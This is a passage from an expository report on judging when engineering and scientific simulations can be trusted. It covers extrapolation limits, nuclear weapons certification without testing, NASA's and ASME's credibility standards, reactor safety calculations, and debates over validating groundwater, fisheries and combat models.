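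On their account, an engineer can defend a prediction outside the tested conditions if three things are true. The basic law must still hold there. The errors must come from embedded models, and each of these must stay within its tested range. The prediction must not depend strongly on anything that hasn't been tested against data.

An embedded model often has a different range from the system as a whole. An architect may design a building in a shape that nobody has tried, but the steel in it may stretch no further than samples have in a laboratory. In the metal part, conductivity depends on temperature and not directly on heat flux, so the team can measure the conductivity of a small sample from 300 to 800 K. With these measurements, the equation correctly predicts 800 K at 200 kilowatts. The prediction extrapolates in heat flux but interpolates in temperature. The original prediction of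 750 K failed because the laboratory had measured the conductivity only at room temperature.

The same structure makes it possible to predict a quantity that nobody has measured. In simplified form, Oliver and colleagues write

- the reliable law as R(u, τ) = 0
- the measured output as y = Y(u, τ)
- the quantity of interest as q = Q(u, τ)

For the metal part, u is the temperature throughout the metal and τ is the conductivity. Measurements of y help the analyst correct τ, which changes her prediction of q. Adding a discrepancy function to y would not correct the prediction of q, and she has no data to fit a separate discrepancy function for q.

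The condition that a prediction must not depend on anything untested is easy to overlook. Measurements of the heat carried away by the cooling water, for example, would have agreed perfectly with the model without testing the conductivity, on which the peak temperature depends. Oliver and colleagues recommend using a sensitivity analysis to find out what the prediction depends on, then checking that the validation data depend on it too.

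They tried their approach on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper. The reliable law is Newton's second law, and the embedded models are simple formulas for the forces from the spring and the damper. In the simulated "real" system, the fluid in the damper warms up as the weight moves, which changes the damper's resistance. The analyst's formula ignores this. She has noisy measurements of position for masses of 1 and 2, and has to predict a quantity she hasn't measured, the maximum speed, for a mass of 5.

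How much she can justify depends on what she knows. Suppose she trusts the damper formula and fits the model to the data for the lighter mass. The errors are small, but some measurements lie so far outside the model's narrow error bars that they are practically impossible if the model is right. She has to reject the model because she can't explain the errors and so can't tell how large they would be for a heavier mass.

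If a modeller knows that the damper formula is wrong but not why, she can let the damping vary at random and widen the error bars until they cover the data. She still has no reason to think that the error bars would be wide enough for a mass of 5, which is outside the tested conditions.

Now suppose she has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should the damping. Error bars fitted to a light mass should then be more than wide enough for a heavy one. When she tested this by fitting the model to each mass separately, the variation in damping needed to explain the data fell by nearly 44 percent between the mass of 1 and the mass of 2, as she expected. The true value for the mass of 5 also had a reasonable probability under her prediction.

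Noticing the heat gave her a testable reason to extend the error bars, though it didn't change her formula or her data. The example is small, and she had to extrapolate from a mass of 2 to a mass of 5. The approach also can't detect physics that nobody has thought of, and Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that such an effect could dominate the prediction without showing up in any of the validation data. They add that for many embedded models, nobody has yet worked out which variables define the tested range.

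Crater did not meet these conditions. Its formula was fitted entirely to data, so engineers had no separate law to rely on for larger projectiles. The foam's diameter was also three times the tested limit.

### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of these conditions. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. Since 2001, the laboratories have used a framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). At Congress's request, a National Academies committee reviewed QMU in a 2009 report.

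The framework divides the operation of a weapon into stages and asks how comfortably each one will work. The committee gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, with an uncertainty of 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is the difference between the two voltages, and the uncertainty U is the sum of the two uncertainties:

M/U = (150 − 100) / (10 + 5) = 3.3

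A ratio above 1 means the stage should work even if both errors are as large as the stated uncertainties and both reduce the margin. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who set out the approach in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, want the ratio to be well above 1 for every key characteristic. Engineers can measure the voltages for a detonator directly, but for the stages of a nuclear explosion they have to use simulations to calculate the margins and help estimate the uncertainties.

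A large margin reduces the need for an accurate prediction, but the ratio of margin to U is only as reliable as the estimate of U. For the flat metal part, the margin is 30 K and the uncertain conductivity gives a U of 24 K, so the ratio is 1.25, which looks adequate. Including the model-form error of 50 K in U would have lowered the ratio to 0.4.

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports similar gaps in the laboratories' estimates of U. The laboratories concentrated on how the output changed when they varied the inputs. Their codes omitted some physical processes and modelled others only crudely. In practice, the laboratories didn't estimate discretisation error, so they could mistake a numerical error for a gap in the physics. The report also notes an unstated assumption that an imperfect code can still calculate sensitivities correctly.

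Four adjustable parameters, which the committee called "knobs", posed the most serious problem for extrapolation. They stood in for processes that scientists didn't understand in detail, and the laboratories set them to match old underground tests and other experiments. The committee described them as the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. They are embedded models in Oliver's sense, but without a detailed theory it is hard to know which changes to a weapon would take them outside their tested range.

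The laboratories also had no agreed definition of U, so some estimates might represent one standard deviation and others two. If the 15 volts in the detonator example were one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of failure would be about 1 in 2,300. If they were two standard deviations, it would be less than 1 in 10 billion. The true distribution might also have longer tails than a normal one, which would make failure more likely in either case.

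The committee still judged the framework sound and valuable, and recommended that the laboratories use it more. It makes them state uncertainties they might otherwise leave vague, and it can show how a weapon's margins change as its parts age. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, had also called for refinements and better management. A senior manager at Sandia, cited in the National Academies' report, called uncertainty quantification a goal rather than a reality. These criticisms describe the framework as it was in the 2000s, and the laboratories may have addressed some of them since.

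The case for trusting a simulation of a nuclear weapon that has hardly changed since its design was tested is much stronger than the case for using Crater on the Columbia foam. The laboratories have records of full-scale explosions and can do smaller experiments on individual processes. But replacing ageing parts gradually moves a weapon away from the tested design, and a new warhead could be further away still. The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs. They urged the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness, because experts had to judge, without an established method, whether the simulation's error on a new design would resemble its errors on the old ones.

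One proposed warhead would have reduced this dependence by having larger margins for error at each stage. Its designers could provide them by relaxing the size and weight limits that had constrained older weapons. This is a sensible way to design something that nobody can test, but someone still has to decide how large the margins should be.

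## How do standards decide that a simulation is good enough for a decision?

The main standards for judging simulations share the principle that engineers should demand more evidence when a wrong decision could do more harm and when the decision depends more on the model. An analyst can rely on a quick check when using a simulation to choose a desk lamp bracket, but needs far more evidence when using one to certify a heat shield for a crewed spacecraft. She would need less if the shield had already flown many times and the flight records could settle the question without the simulation.

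NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) applies this principle in detail. NASA began writing it after the Columbia accident and issued the first permanent version in 2008. Of the current version's 43 requirements, 8 concern planning, 15 building and testing the model, and 20 using it and reporting the results. Most require a project to keep a record, for example of the model's assumptions, units or known defects. Often a project can comply by recording that it didn't do the activity in question. A few requirements go further and oblige engineers to verify the model, validate it, and either stay within the tested conditions or put a warning on the results.

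### Which models need the full standard?

NASA suggests rating each model on two scales. The first is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic. A decision that could lead to a death or the total loss of a vehicle is catastrophic, and one that could cause a minor injury is moderate. The second is the model's influence on the decision, which depends on what other information the engineers have.

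| Influence | Other information available |
|---|---|
| 5, controlling | No data on the real system or a similar one, and no other model |
| 4, significant | Ample data on similar systems, or credible results from another model |
| 3, moderate | Ample data on similar systems, plus either limited data on the real one or another credible model |
| 2, minor | Some data on the real system, or limited data on it plus some on similar systems and another credible model |
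| 1, negligible | Ample data on the real system, or some data on it plus data on similar systems and another credible model |

The two ratings place the model in a matrix, where "Full" means that the model is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement. "Discretion" leaves the choice to the project's managers and NASA's Technical Authority, which acts as an engineering check on them. "Low" means there is no pressing reason to apply the standard.

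| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4 | Low | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3 | Low | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2 | Low | Low | Low | Discretion | Discretion |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Discretion |

A team with no data can move from 5 to 4 on the influence scale by finding a second credible model, and if the consequence is moderate, this takes it from "full" to "discretion". But two models can share an error, as the five teams' models of the slab did. The scale would be safer if a second model counted only when its main assumptions differed from those of the first.

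### Eleven scores from 0 to 4

A model's developers score its capability on five factors: the data they built it from, verification, validation, technical review, and how well they managed the work. Later users score the results on six more: how well the new use suits the model, the quality of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty, how well they know which inputs most affect the results, technical review, and management.

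A score of 0 means insufficient evidence, and 4 means close to ideal. A model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for it. The table paraphrases the levels for validation and for the *use assessment*, which compares a proposed use with what the model was built and tested to do.

| Level | Validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every output agrees with measurements of the real system, in its real environment and over its whole operating range | The new use is inside the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses |
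| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | The new use is inside the range where engineers have verified the model and differs only slightly from earlier uses |
| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements of a representative system, at conditions within the real system's range | The new use is inside the limits within which the model can run and differs moderately from earlier uses |
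| 1 | The concept behind the model suits the problem, but nobody need have compared its output with measurements | The type of model, its purpose and its assumptions suit the new use, but that use is very different from earlier ones or is the model's first |

For validation levels 2 to 4, a more detailed model can stand in for the measurements if it has reached the same level itself.

The number alone can be misleading because it doesn't show whether the new use is inside the validation domain. A model can score 3 for use assessment even when the new use is an extrapolation. A model being used for the first time scores only 1, even if that use is well inside the domain.

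Each project sets its own criteria for agreement between simulation and measurement, but NASA requires at least some overlap between their uncertainty intervals. That minimum is weak. For the part with the bolt hole, the simulation gave 402 K and the sensor 415 K. With bands of two standard uncertainties, the simulation's interval runs from about 394 to 410 K and the sensor's from 409 to 421 K. The intervals just overlap, even though the 13 K difference exceeds the combined validation band of 10.3 K. A project that wants a meaningful score therefore needs a stricter criterion, such as a tolerance based on the decision.

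The other factors have similar scales. For uncertainty, a 1 means analysts have described the sources in words, and a 3 means they have carried all known sources through to most of the outputs. For sensitivity, NASA suggests that a 3 means analysts know how the results respond to between 20 and 50 percent of the inputs and parameters, including many of the most influential. The top score for technical review requires independent reviewers to reproduce the outcomes.

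### Why not average the scores?

Suppose one model scores 0 on validation and 4 on the other four capability factors, while another scores 3 on all five. The first has the higher average, 3.2 compared with 3.0, so a manager who looked only at averages would prefer it even though nobody has shown that it matches reality.

NASA considers the factors largely independent and therefore advises against combining them or comparing one with another. Good project management can't make up for missing measurements. The levels are also only ranks. In validation, the step from level 1 to level 2 brings in the first measurements and the step from level 3 to level 4 extends them to the full range, but nobody has established that the two steps are worth the same.

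NASA only advises against averaging the scores, so doing it doesn't break any of the standard's 43 requirements. The advice reverses NASA's earlier position. The 2008 version had eight factors and required analysts to combine them into one overall score, according to *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010), a set of slides by the chair of the group that developed the standard.

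### What the decision maker has to know

A report to a decision maker must contain more than the result and the scores. NASA requires analysts to give an explicit warning, with at least a rough estimate of its effect, about any of these:

- acceptance criteria that the model failed to meet
- broken assumptions
- use beyond the model's limits
- warnings and error messages from the program
- an unfavourable use assessment
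- problems in setting up or running the model
- waived requirements
- known defects that nobody has fixed

The report must also give the uncertainty in numbers or in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. It must cover the qualifications of the people involved, the findings of any technical reviews, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. NASA recommends including dissenting opinions.

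A manager needs the caveats because they can't tell from the result alone whether anyone has tested the model near the operating heat flux. The flat metal part's predicted temperature of 750 K is below the 780 K limit either way.

Analysts who use a model outside its permitted uses or its tested range must attach a warning to the results, which NASA calls a placard. In it, they must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Suppose the team had tested the model on the flat part at 40 and 100 kilowatts per square metre and then predicted the temperature at 200. They would have to write on the placard that the heat flux was twice the highest tested value. They would then estimate the error at 200 kilowatts from the earlier errors, which were 2 K at 40 kilowatts and 11 K at 100. If the error kept growing as the same power of the heat flux, it would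 reach about 40 K, which is more than the 30 K margin. The real error was 50 K, so the estimate would have been too low, but recording it would still have been enough to stop the approval.

### Who sets the pass mark?

NASA sets no minimum score. Each project records its own thresholds, and the report to the decision maker must show any gap between those thresholds and the scores. The standard's accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) adds that a project can meet all the requirements and still have low scores.

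Projects set their own thresholds because no single pass mark would suit every mission. Many NASA missions consist of a single spacecraft. The handbook points out that nobody can compare a model with the real system in its real environment before it flies, so the highest possible validation score before a first mission is 3. A universal pass mark of 4 would prevent all these missions from flying, and a mark low enough for every mission would be too lenient for a part that engineers can test cheaply. However, a project short of time or money has a motive to set its thresholds too low, and the Technical Authority is supposed to prevent it from doing so.

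Projects can also *tailor* the standard, which means changing or dropping requirements with the Technical Authority's approval. For example, the handbook suggests that a project might justifiably drop the uncertainty requirements for a static model that has no way of handling uncertainty. Elsewhere it warns that such analyses can give misleading results and recommends at least describing the uncertainty in words. That seems the better advice. The flat-slab model is static and gives a single answer, and 750 K looked safe because that answer had no error estimate.

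The standard is mandatory only where a programme, project or office directive cites it. NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions but doesn't require it for all of them. This policy goes back to a dispute over the first version, which, Zang reports, five of NASA's ten centres opposed adopting in 2008. They objected that its scope was unclear, its paperwork was heavy, it shouldn't include a scale, and NASA should issue guidance instead of requirements. The Chief Engineer insisted on the scale, and NASA issued the standard without making it mandatory.

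The complaint about paperwork is hard to judge. The aerospace company Lockheed Martin estimated that compliance would add 1 percent to the cost of its modelling projects, but its development processes were already very mature, so a less organised team would probably pay more. Zang also observed that NASA's centres were willing to impose the standard on contractors but very reluctant to follow it themselves. Engineers particularly disliked having to admit that they had no uncertainty estimate.

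### Which size of implant should be tested?

NASA uses its matrix mainly to decide whether to apply the standard, while in medicine the same two ratings determine how much of each kind of evidence to collect. ASME describes the method in V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices that it now calls VVUQ 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a closely related method in its November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

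ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the standard to a *tibial tray*, the metal plate that a surgeon fixes to the top of the shinbone in a knee replacement. A tray has to survive years of walking, so manufacturers test it for fatigue by clamping one half and pressing down on the other half millions of times. Trays come in many sizes, and testing every one would be slow and expensive. The manufacturer can instead simulate the test for each size and physically test only the one most likely to break.

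An analyst starts with the *question of interest*, which is the question the manufacturer has to answer. In this example, the manufacturer has to determine which size will do worst in the fatigue test. The analyst then defines the *context of use*, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. The model will calculate the highest stress in each size under the test load, and the manufacturer will test the size with the highest stress.

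Next she rates the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. The ratings and stresses that follow are fictitious. She uses the model to choose the size, but a physical test follows and the manufacturer has experience with older trays, so she might rate the model's influence as medium. If the model leads her to choose the wrong size, a weaker one could reach patients untested and break, and those patients would need another operation. This consequence is serious, so she might rate the model risk as medium to high.

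The risk determines the *credibility goals*. V&V 40 has 13 credibility factors, which cover the software, the numerical error, the model and its inputs, the comparison with experiments, and how relevant that comparison is to the context of use. For each factor, the analyst lists possible levels of effort and chooses one that suits the risk. For discretisation error, she could do nothing, compare two grids for one size, or estimate the error for every size. At this level of risk, she would probably choose the last.

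Finally, she collects the evidence and judges whether it is adequate. A related practice from the standards organisation ASTM (2019) shows what such evidence might look like. One laboratory glued strain gauges to two places on a tray and compared the measured stresses with those from a simulation. The simulated stress was 6.8 percent too low in one place and 3.1 percent too high in the other.

Whether that is good enough depends on how close the peak stresses in the different sizes are. Suppose the simulated peaks are 410 megapascals for size 4, 400 for size 3 and 360 for size 5. If the simulation is off by the same percentage for every size, the ranking is still right, but comparisons at two places on a tray can't establish that. If the error could be anywhere from −6.8 to +3.1 percent for each size separately, the real stress could be as low as 398 in size 4 and as high as 429 in size 3,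 so either could be the worst. Size 5 can't be, because its real stress could be at most 386. The manufacturer should therefore test sizes 3 and 4. ASTM likewise advises taking the difference into account when choosing the worst-case size.

The same model would need much more evidence in another context of use. If the manufacturer wanted to skip the physical test, the model's influence on the decision would rise sharply. The ranking would no longer be enough, because the decision would also depend on accurate stresses and an accurate fatigue strength for the metal. If the question were how long the tray lasts in a patient, even a perfect simulation of the test wouldn't answer it, because the load in the body generally differs from the load in the test, as ASTM notes.

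When the evidence falls short, the analyst can gather more, improve the model, or give it a smaller role. Testing two sizes instead of one, for example, gives the model a smaller role and may be cheaper than another round of validation. The FDA's guidance allows many kinds of evidence, including bench tests, results from living subjects and comparisons with data from a population of patients. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, and neither the FDA nor NASA sets a universal score that a model must reach.

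V&V 40 covers how much evidence manufacturers should seek, but most of the methods are in ASME's other standards. ASME's portfolio listed 11 documents in March 2026, including the standards for solid mechanics and for fluid flow and heat transfer, a guide to managing a model over its life, and a guide to choosing simulation software. Another document, for aircraft structures, wasn't on the list. *VVUQ 90 Credibility Assurance Framework for Aircraft Structures*, an abstract by Syberg, the Boeing engineer who chairs the subcommittee, describes a process that also grades the checks by the criticality and risk of each application. Manufacturers hope to use it to certify airframes with fewer physical tests.

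### Reactors and driverless cars

US nuclear regulation sets a limit on the temperature a simulation predicts, but not on the quality of the model. Operators must show by calculation that if a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal cladding around the fuel will stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C). Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let them use either deliberately pessimistic assumptions or a realistic simulation that accounts for its uncertainty. Operators who choose the realistic simulation must show a high probability of staying under the limit, and the commission accepts 95 percent in its guidance.

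A common method is to run the simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The highest result is above the 95th percentile with slightly more than 95 percent confidence. If that result is under the limit, the calculation passes.

This protects against bad luck in the sampling, but not against physics that the program leaves out. The commission therefore also reviews how the developers built the model. Its Regulatory Guide 1.203, from 2005, describes a process in which developers rank the physical phenomena by importance and check the model against experiments. Many of those experiments use scaled-down facilities, and ASME has a standard, VVUQ 30.1, for analysing how these differ from a full-size plant. A presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to overhaul its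 regulations, so some of these details may have changed.

Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer can use simulation as part of its safety evidence if it shows that the simulation tools are credible. Assessors consider what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce test data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the conditions in which the car will drive. Under United Nations guidelines for automated driving, assessors also consider the consequences for safety and how much the simulation influences the decision, much as NASA does. Approval still involves physical tests, which give the authorities some chance of detecting errors in the simulation.

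The nuclear approach gives a clearer answer than NASA's scores, but it needs a quantity with an agreed limit and decades of experiments on the phenomena that affect that quantity. It is less suited to cars, because one number can't cover all the ways a car can fail.

### Does a good score mean a good prediction?

Szabó, an engineer whose company sells simulation software, argues that decision makers need to know whether a simulation's predictions are accurate enough, but that ASME's and NASA's standards instead require evidence that engineers carried out suitable checks. He points out that NASA's charts rate the maturity of a process from 0 to 4 and don't estimate the prediction error. In one of his examples, engineers have to calculate all of a spacecraft's safety margins to within 3 percent, and nobody can tell whether they have succeeded from a score of 3 for verification and 2 for validation.

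He is right about the scores. Neither the verification score nor the uncertainty score would reflect the 50 K missing from the flat-slab model's result. The model could earn a 4 for verification because its program solves the equation exactly, and a 3 for uncertainty because the team carried the known 5 percent error in conductivity through to the result.

Zang quotes NASA's 2008 standard as stating that its credibility scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale is meant to structure a discussion, as a risk matrix does, and to show where the evidence is thin. The standard treats the estimated error as a separate item in the report. The scale is based on the assumption that more rigorous work makes results more credible if everything else, including the estimated uncertainty, is equal. That is plausible, but it could be tested by comparing the scores of many past models with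 the errors later found in them.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a project can satisfy the uncertainty requirement by stating that it has no estimate. For a critical decision, it would be reasonable to require an uncertainty estimate for each quantity of interest, or at least a margin large enough to make an estimate unnecessary. Szabó goes further and wants organisations to make software suppliers show that they meet clear technical criteria. Such a rule could still be a good one even though his company would presumably benefit from it.

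Error estimates are easiest to require when analysts can readily make them, as in the spacecraft example, where they can refine the grid and estimate the numerical error in each margin. In another of Szabó's examples, a commanding officer must choose between destroying a damaged military helicopter and having it flown 250 miles for repair. He needs the probability that it will fail on the way, but probably nobody has tested a helicopter with that damage. Any figure the engineers gave him would depend heavily on extrapolation and judgement, so he would also need to know what data they had used, how much the damage differed from anything they had tested, and whether anyone independent had checked their work.

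## Can models of open natural systems and of people be validated at all?

Governments use simulations of aquifers, epidemics and wars to make decisions, but nobody can build another of these systems to test, as engineers can build another tibial tray and break it. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Most of their examples come from groundwater and geochemistry, including models of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

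They use both words more strictly than engineers do. For them, verifying a model means showing that it is true, not just that its equations are solved correctly. They would call a program "valid" if it had no detectable flaws, but they would not use the word for its results at a particular site. Part of their objection is to official definitions of the time, such as the US Department of Energy's definition of validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

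### Why a match proves so little

Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. Statements about the world are hardly ever closed in this sense. They imagine a scientist who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but a colleague finds that she has gone out because her mother has died. Her statement honestly described what she intended, but it left out circumstances that could change her plans.

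Models of natural systems are open partly because nobody knows all their inputs. Hydrologists usually measure how easily water passes through rock at a much smaller scale than the cells of their models, which can be metres or kilometres across, and they generally don't know how to convert measurements from one scale to the other. More drilling helps only up to a point, because closely spaced boreholes would change how water moves through the rock. To know the rock's properties perfectly, hydrologists would have to mine out the whole region. The data also rest on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks contain evidence that they haven't.

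Comparing a model with measurements doesn't fill these gaps. The modeller may be unable to tell which assumption is wrong if the model disagrees with the data, and even if it agrees, another model might have agreed just as well, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*.

A fictitious aquifer shows how this can happen. Rain soaks evenly into the ground between two parallel rivers 2 kilometres apart, and the groundwater flows sideways to the nearer river. Midway between the rivers, the water table stands above them by

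height = R × L² / (8T)

where R is the depth of water that soaks in each year, L is the distance between the rivers, and T is the transmissivity, which measures how easily the whole layer carries water. The hydrologist has measured a height of 1 metre but knows neither R nor T. She wants to know how long a dissolved contaminant would take to reach a river from a spill 900 metres away. The layer is 20 metres thick and pores make up a fifth of it.

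| Water soaking in (m per year) | Transmissivity (m² per year) | Height of water table | Time to reach the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 1 m | 92 years |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 1 m | 46 years |
| 0.4 | 200,000 | 1 m | 23 years |

All three models fit the measured water levels perfectly, and a thousand more wells wouldn't distinguish them, because in steady conditions the water level everywhere depends only on the ratio of R to T. The travel time depends on R itself, so a hydrologist who doubled both values by mistake would still match the measured water levels but predict the wrong travel time.

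It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that a model is true because it matches observations. The colleague who finds the scientist at home with her paper can't infer that it is raining. According to Oreskes and colleagues, a match can only *confirm* a model to some degree, never completely. This means that it makes the model more probable, especially when the matching observations are many and varied.

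They also criticise a common procedure in which hydrologists calibrate a model to half of their data and compare it with the other half. The match is usually poor, so the hydrologists adjust the model again, which makes the second half calibration data too. Engineers should accept this objection, because it follows from their own rule that calibration data can't validate a model.

The logic is sound, but it applies to far more than the earth sciences. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general statement about the natural world can be certain. That includes statements about the heated metal part, where a recalibrated model and a buggy program gave the same peak temperature at every heat flux. The difference between the metal and the aquifer is practical. The team can cut a sample of the alloy and measure its conductivity directly. The hydrologist can sometimes do something similar by dating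 the groundwater, which would show roughly how long it has been travelling and rule out at least one row of the table. But she can't cut out the aquifer and test it under the conditions it will be under in a thousand years.

### Adequate for what, and who decides?

The usual reply is that most of this argument is correct, but that validation was never meant to establish truth. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, observed that some ecologists considered validation essential and others impossible, and argued that it doesn't certify a model as true. Engineers had reached a similar position, since they define validation relative to a model's intended use.

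In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker develops this reply into the *adequacy-for-purpose* view that people should judge a model by its fitness for particular purposes. All three rows of the aquifer table give the right water level, so any of them is adequate for deciding how deep to dig a cellar, but none is adequate for deciding how urgently to clean up the spill.

Climate scientists have judged models in this way. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they used models from CMIP6, an international comparison of climate simulations. They excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This makes sense if a model's errors affect some variables more than others, though it would be odd if validating a model meant showing that it is true.

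Oreskes and colleagues answered an early version of this view in their notes. One group working on Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist Tsang had suggested that if the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, modellers may have to replace the criterion with a more plausible one that is still acceptable, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable.

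If modellers can loosen the criterion after seeing the results, they can call any model adequate. A team can prevent this by setting the tolerance before the test, as in the comparison for the bolted part, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance. For a waste repository, that means deciding how much risk to impose on people who haven't been born, and hydrologists have no special authority to decide that.

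Model builders may also not know what purpose their model will serve. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this kind of objection about processed scientific data, using an example from research on microbes. She argues that because the people who generate data are often not the people who use it, adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good test. A ministry that inherits another agency's simulation faces a similar problem.

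The two sides concede a lot to each other. Oreskes and colleagues agree that a model can perform well against observations, that modellers can report how accurately it fits, and that they should show how closely it corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends. An engineer could accept that as a description of validation. Parker, in a later handbook chapter, grants that limited observations, opaque models and the difficulty of testing one part of a model in isolation can prevent confident conclusions. US environmental regulators eventually replaced the word "validation". In *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), the National Academies prefer "evaluation", after other scientists had tried "history matching" and "quality assurance".

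Even with a new word, people deciding whether to believe a model's next forecast still need to know when its past accuracy is a good guide to its future accuracy.

### What has to be true of the system

Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, a 1992 report for the US military from the research institute RAND, set out conditions for validating a model strongly enough to rely on its predictions. The conditions concern the situation being modelled more than the model. Kell, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of stock assessment methods*, restate them as follows:

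- People can observe and measure the situation.
- They can collect enough informative data about it.
- Its structure stays constant over time.
- Its structure stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.

Constancy over time is a reason to expect the model to be as accurate in the future as it was in the tests, if the conditions are the same. Constancy under omitted conditions is a reason to expect that accuracy even in circumstances that differ from the tests.

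Weather forecasts for the next few days meet these conditions reasonably well. The atmosphere is as open as any aquifer, and forecasters never know its exact state. But the physics doesn't change over those few days, and forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day. So people can measure how far to trust a model even when the system it represents is open.

Groundwater models have a worse record. Hydrologists sometimes check a forecast years later against what happened, which they call a *post-audit*. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future. Some models fail even after matching past data well. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or it had changed in ways they hadn't anticipated, for example because of a shift in climate. In several cases, they had calibrated the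 model with records too short to cover the range of natural conditions.

Five studies are too few to give a failure rate, and a forecast can be inaccurate and still useful. If a model predicts that a well will run dry in 12 years and it takes 15, the town was still right to look for another source. A nuclear waste repository is a much harder case because it has to work for far longer than any record covers. Oreskes and colleagues point out that geological changes at the site are almost certain over that time.

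Models of fish stocks are hard to validate for a different reason. Managers base catch limits on the mass of spawning fish and the rate at which fishing kills them, and nobody can observe either directly. Much of the data comes from fishing boats, and the catch for a given amount of fishing can stay high while a stock declines, perhaps because crews go where the remaining fish are.

Fisheries scientists often remove the latest years of data, refit the model and check whether its estimates stay stable. Kell and colleagues point out that the easiest way to pass this check is to ignore the data. They recommend a *hindcast*, in which the scientist hides recent catch rates from the model, uses it to predict them, and compares the predictions with the observed values. They applied it to yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean and predicted up to three years ahead because managers typically reassess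 tuna stocks every three years. One possible score divides the model's average error by the error of a simple forecast that repeats the last known value. A score above 1 means the simple forecast was more accurate than the model.

A good hindcast supports the model's catch rates more directly than its estimate of how many fish there are. A bad hindcast is still informative. Kell and Levontin found in *Final Report of the ICCAT Short-Term Contract* that an assessment of North Atlantic swordfish had poor prediction skill and that its measures of abundance conflicted with one another.

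### Combat models

Combat models are hard to validate because wars are rare and each one involves different weapons, terrain and opponents. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) concluded that the US Defense Department had become critically dependent on combat models that often had little empirical basis. Both were insiders, and their paper grew out of a workshop of people who had built and used such models.

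In 1989, for example, NATO wanted to know how few divisions could still cover its front line if both sides cut their forces. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45. The analysts who presented them didn't at first discuss the uncertainty or even acknowledge that they disagreed. Officers and analysts also disagreed about whether A-10 attack aircraft should be cut first or last. The large simulations couldn't settle this, because most or all of them omitted some known effects of air power. Some detailed simulations also predicted far higher loss rates than those in any real war.

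Past battles provide some data, but the data are hard to use for prediction. Davis and Blumenthal report that the outcomes bore no relationship to the raw ratio of forces. A pattern appears only when analysts adjust each side's strength for things like terrain, preparation and training. They may not know how large some of these adjustments should be until the battle is over, so the models can be better at explaining a battle than at predicting it.

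The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, has used them to test its own combat model. It reports that for a battle at Mapu between British defenders and Indonesian attackers, the model first predicted the wrong winner. When the analysts gave the British an effectiveness factor of 2.6, the model predicted the right winner, but its figure for the attackers' casualties was still far off. From its tests on modern battles, the institute concluded that the model could predict the winner more than 90 percent of the time if the better-trained side was given a reasonable factor, usually about 2.

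If the analysts can set the factor from training records before the battle, the model's result is a prediction. At Mapu they applied it after a run without it had failed, which is calibration, even though they had good reason to think the British were better trained. In a fair test, someone who doesn't know the outcomes would assign all the factors in advance.

Few organisations did even this much. According to Davis and Blumenthal, the military sometimes accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. They wanted a central office to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. In 1975, the RAND analyst Stockfisch had already called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes his appeal and discusses the same problem.

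### What to do with a bad model

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, called a model bad if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible, or if nobody has the data to judge it. He considered most military combat models bad and looked for ways to use bad models without misleading anyone.

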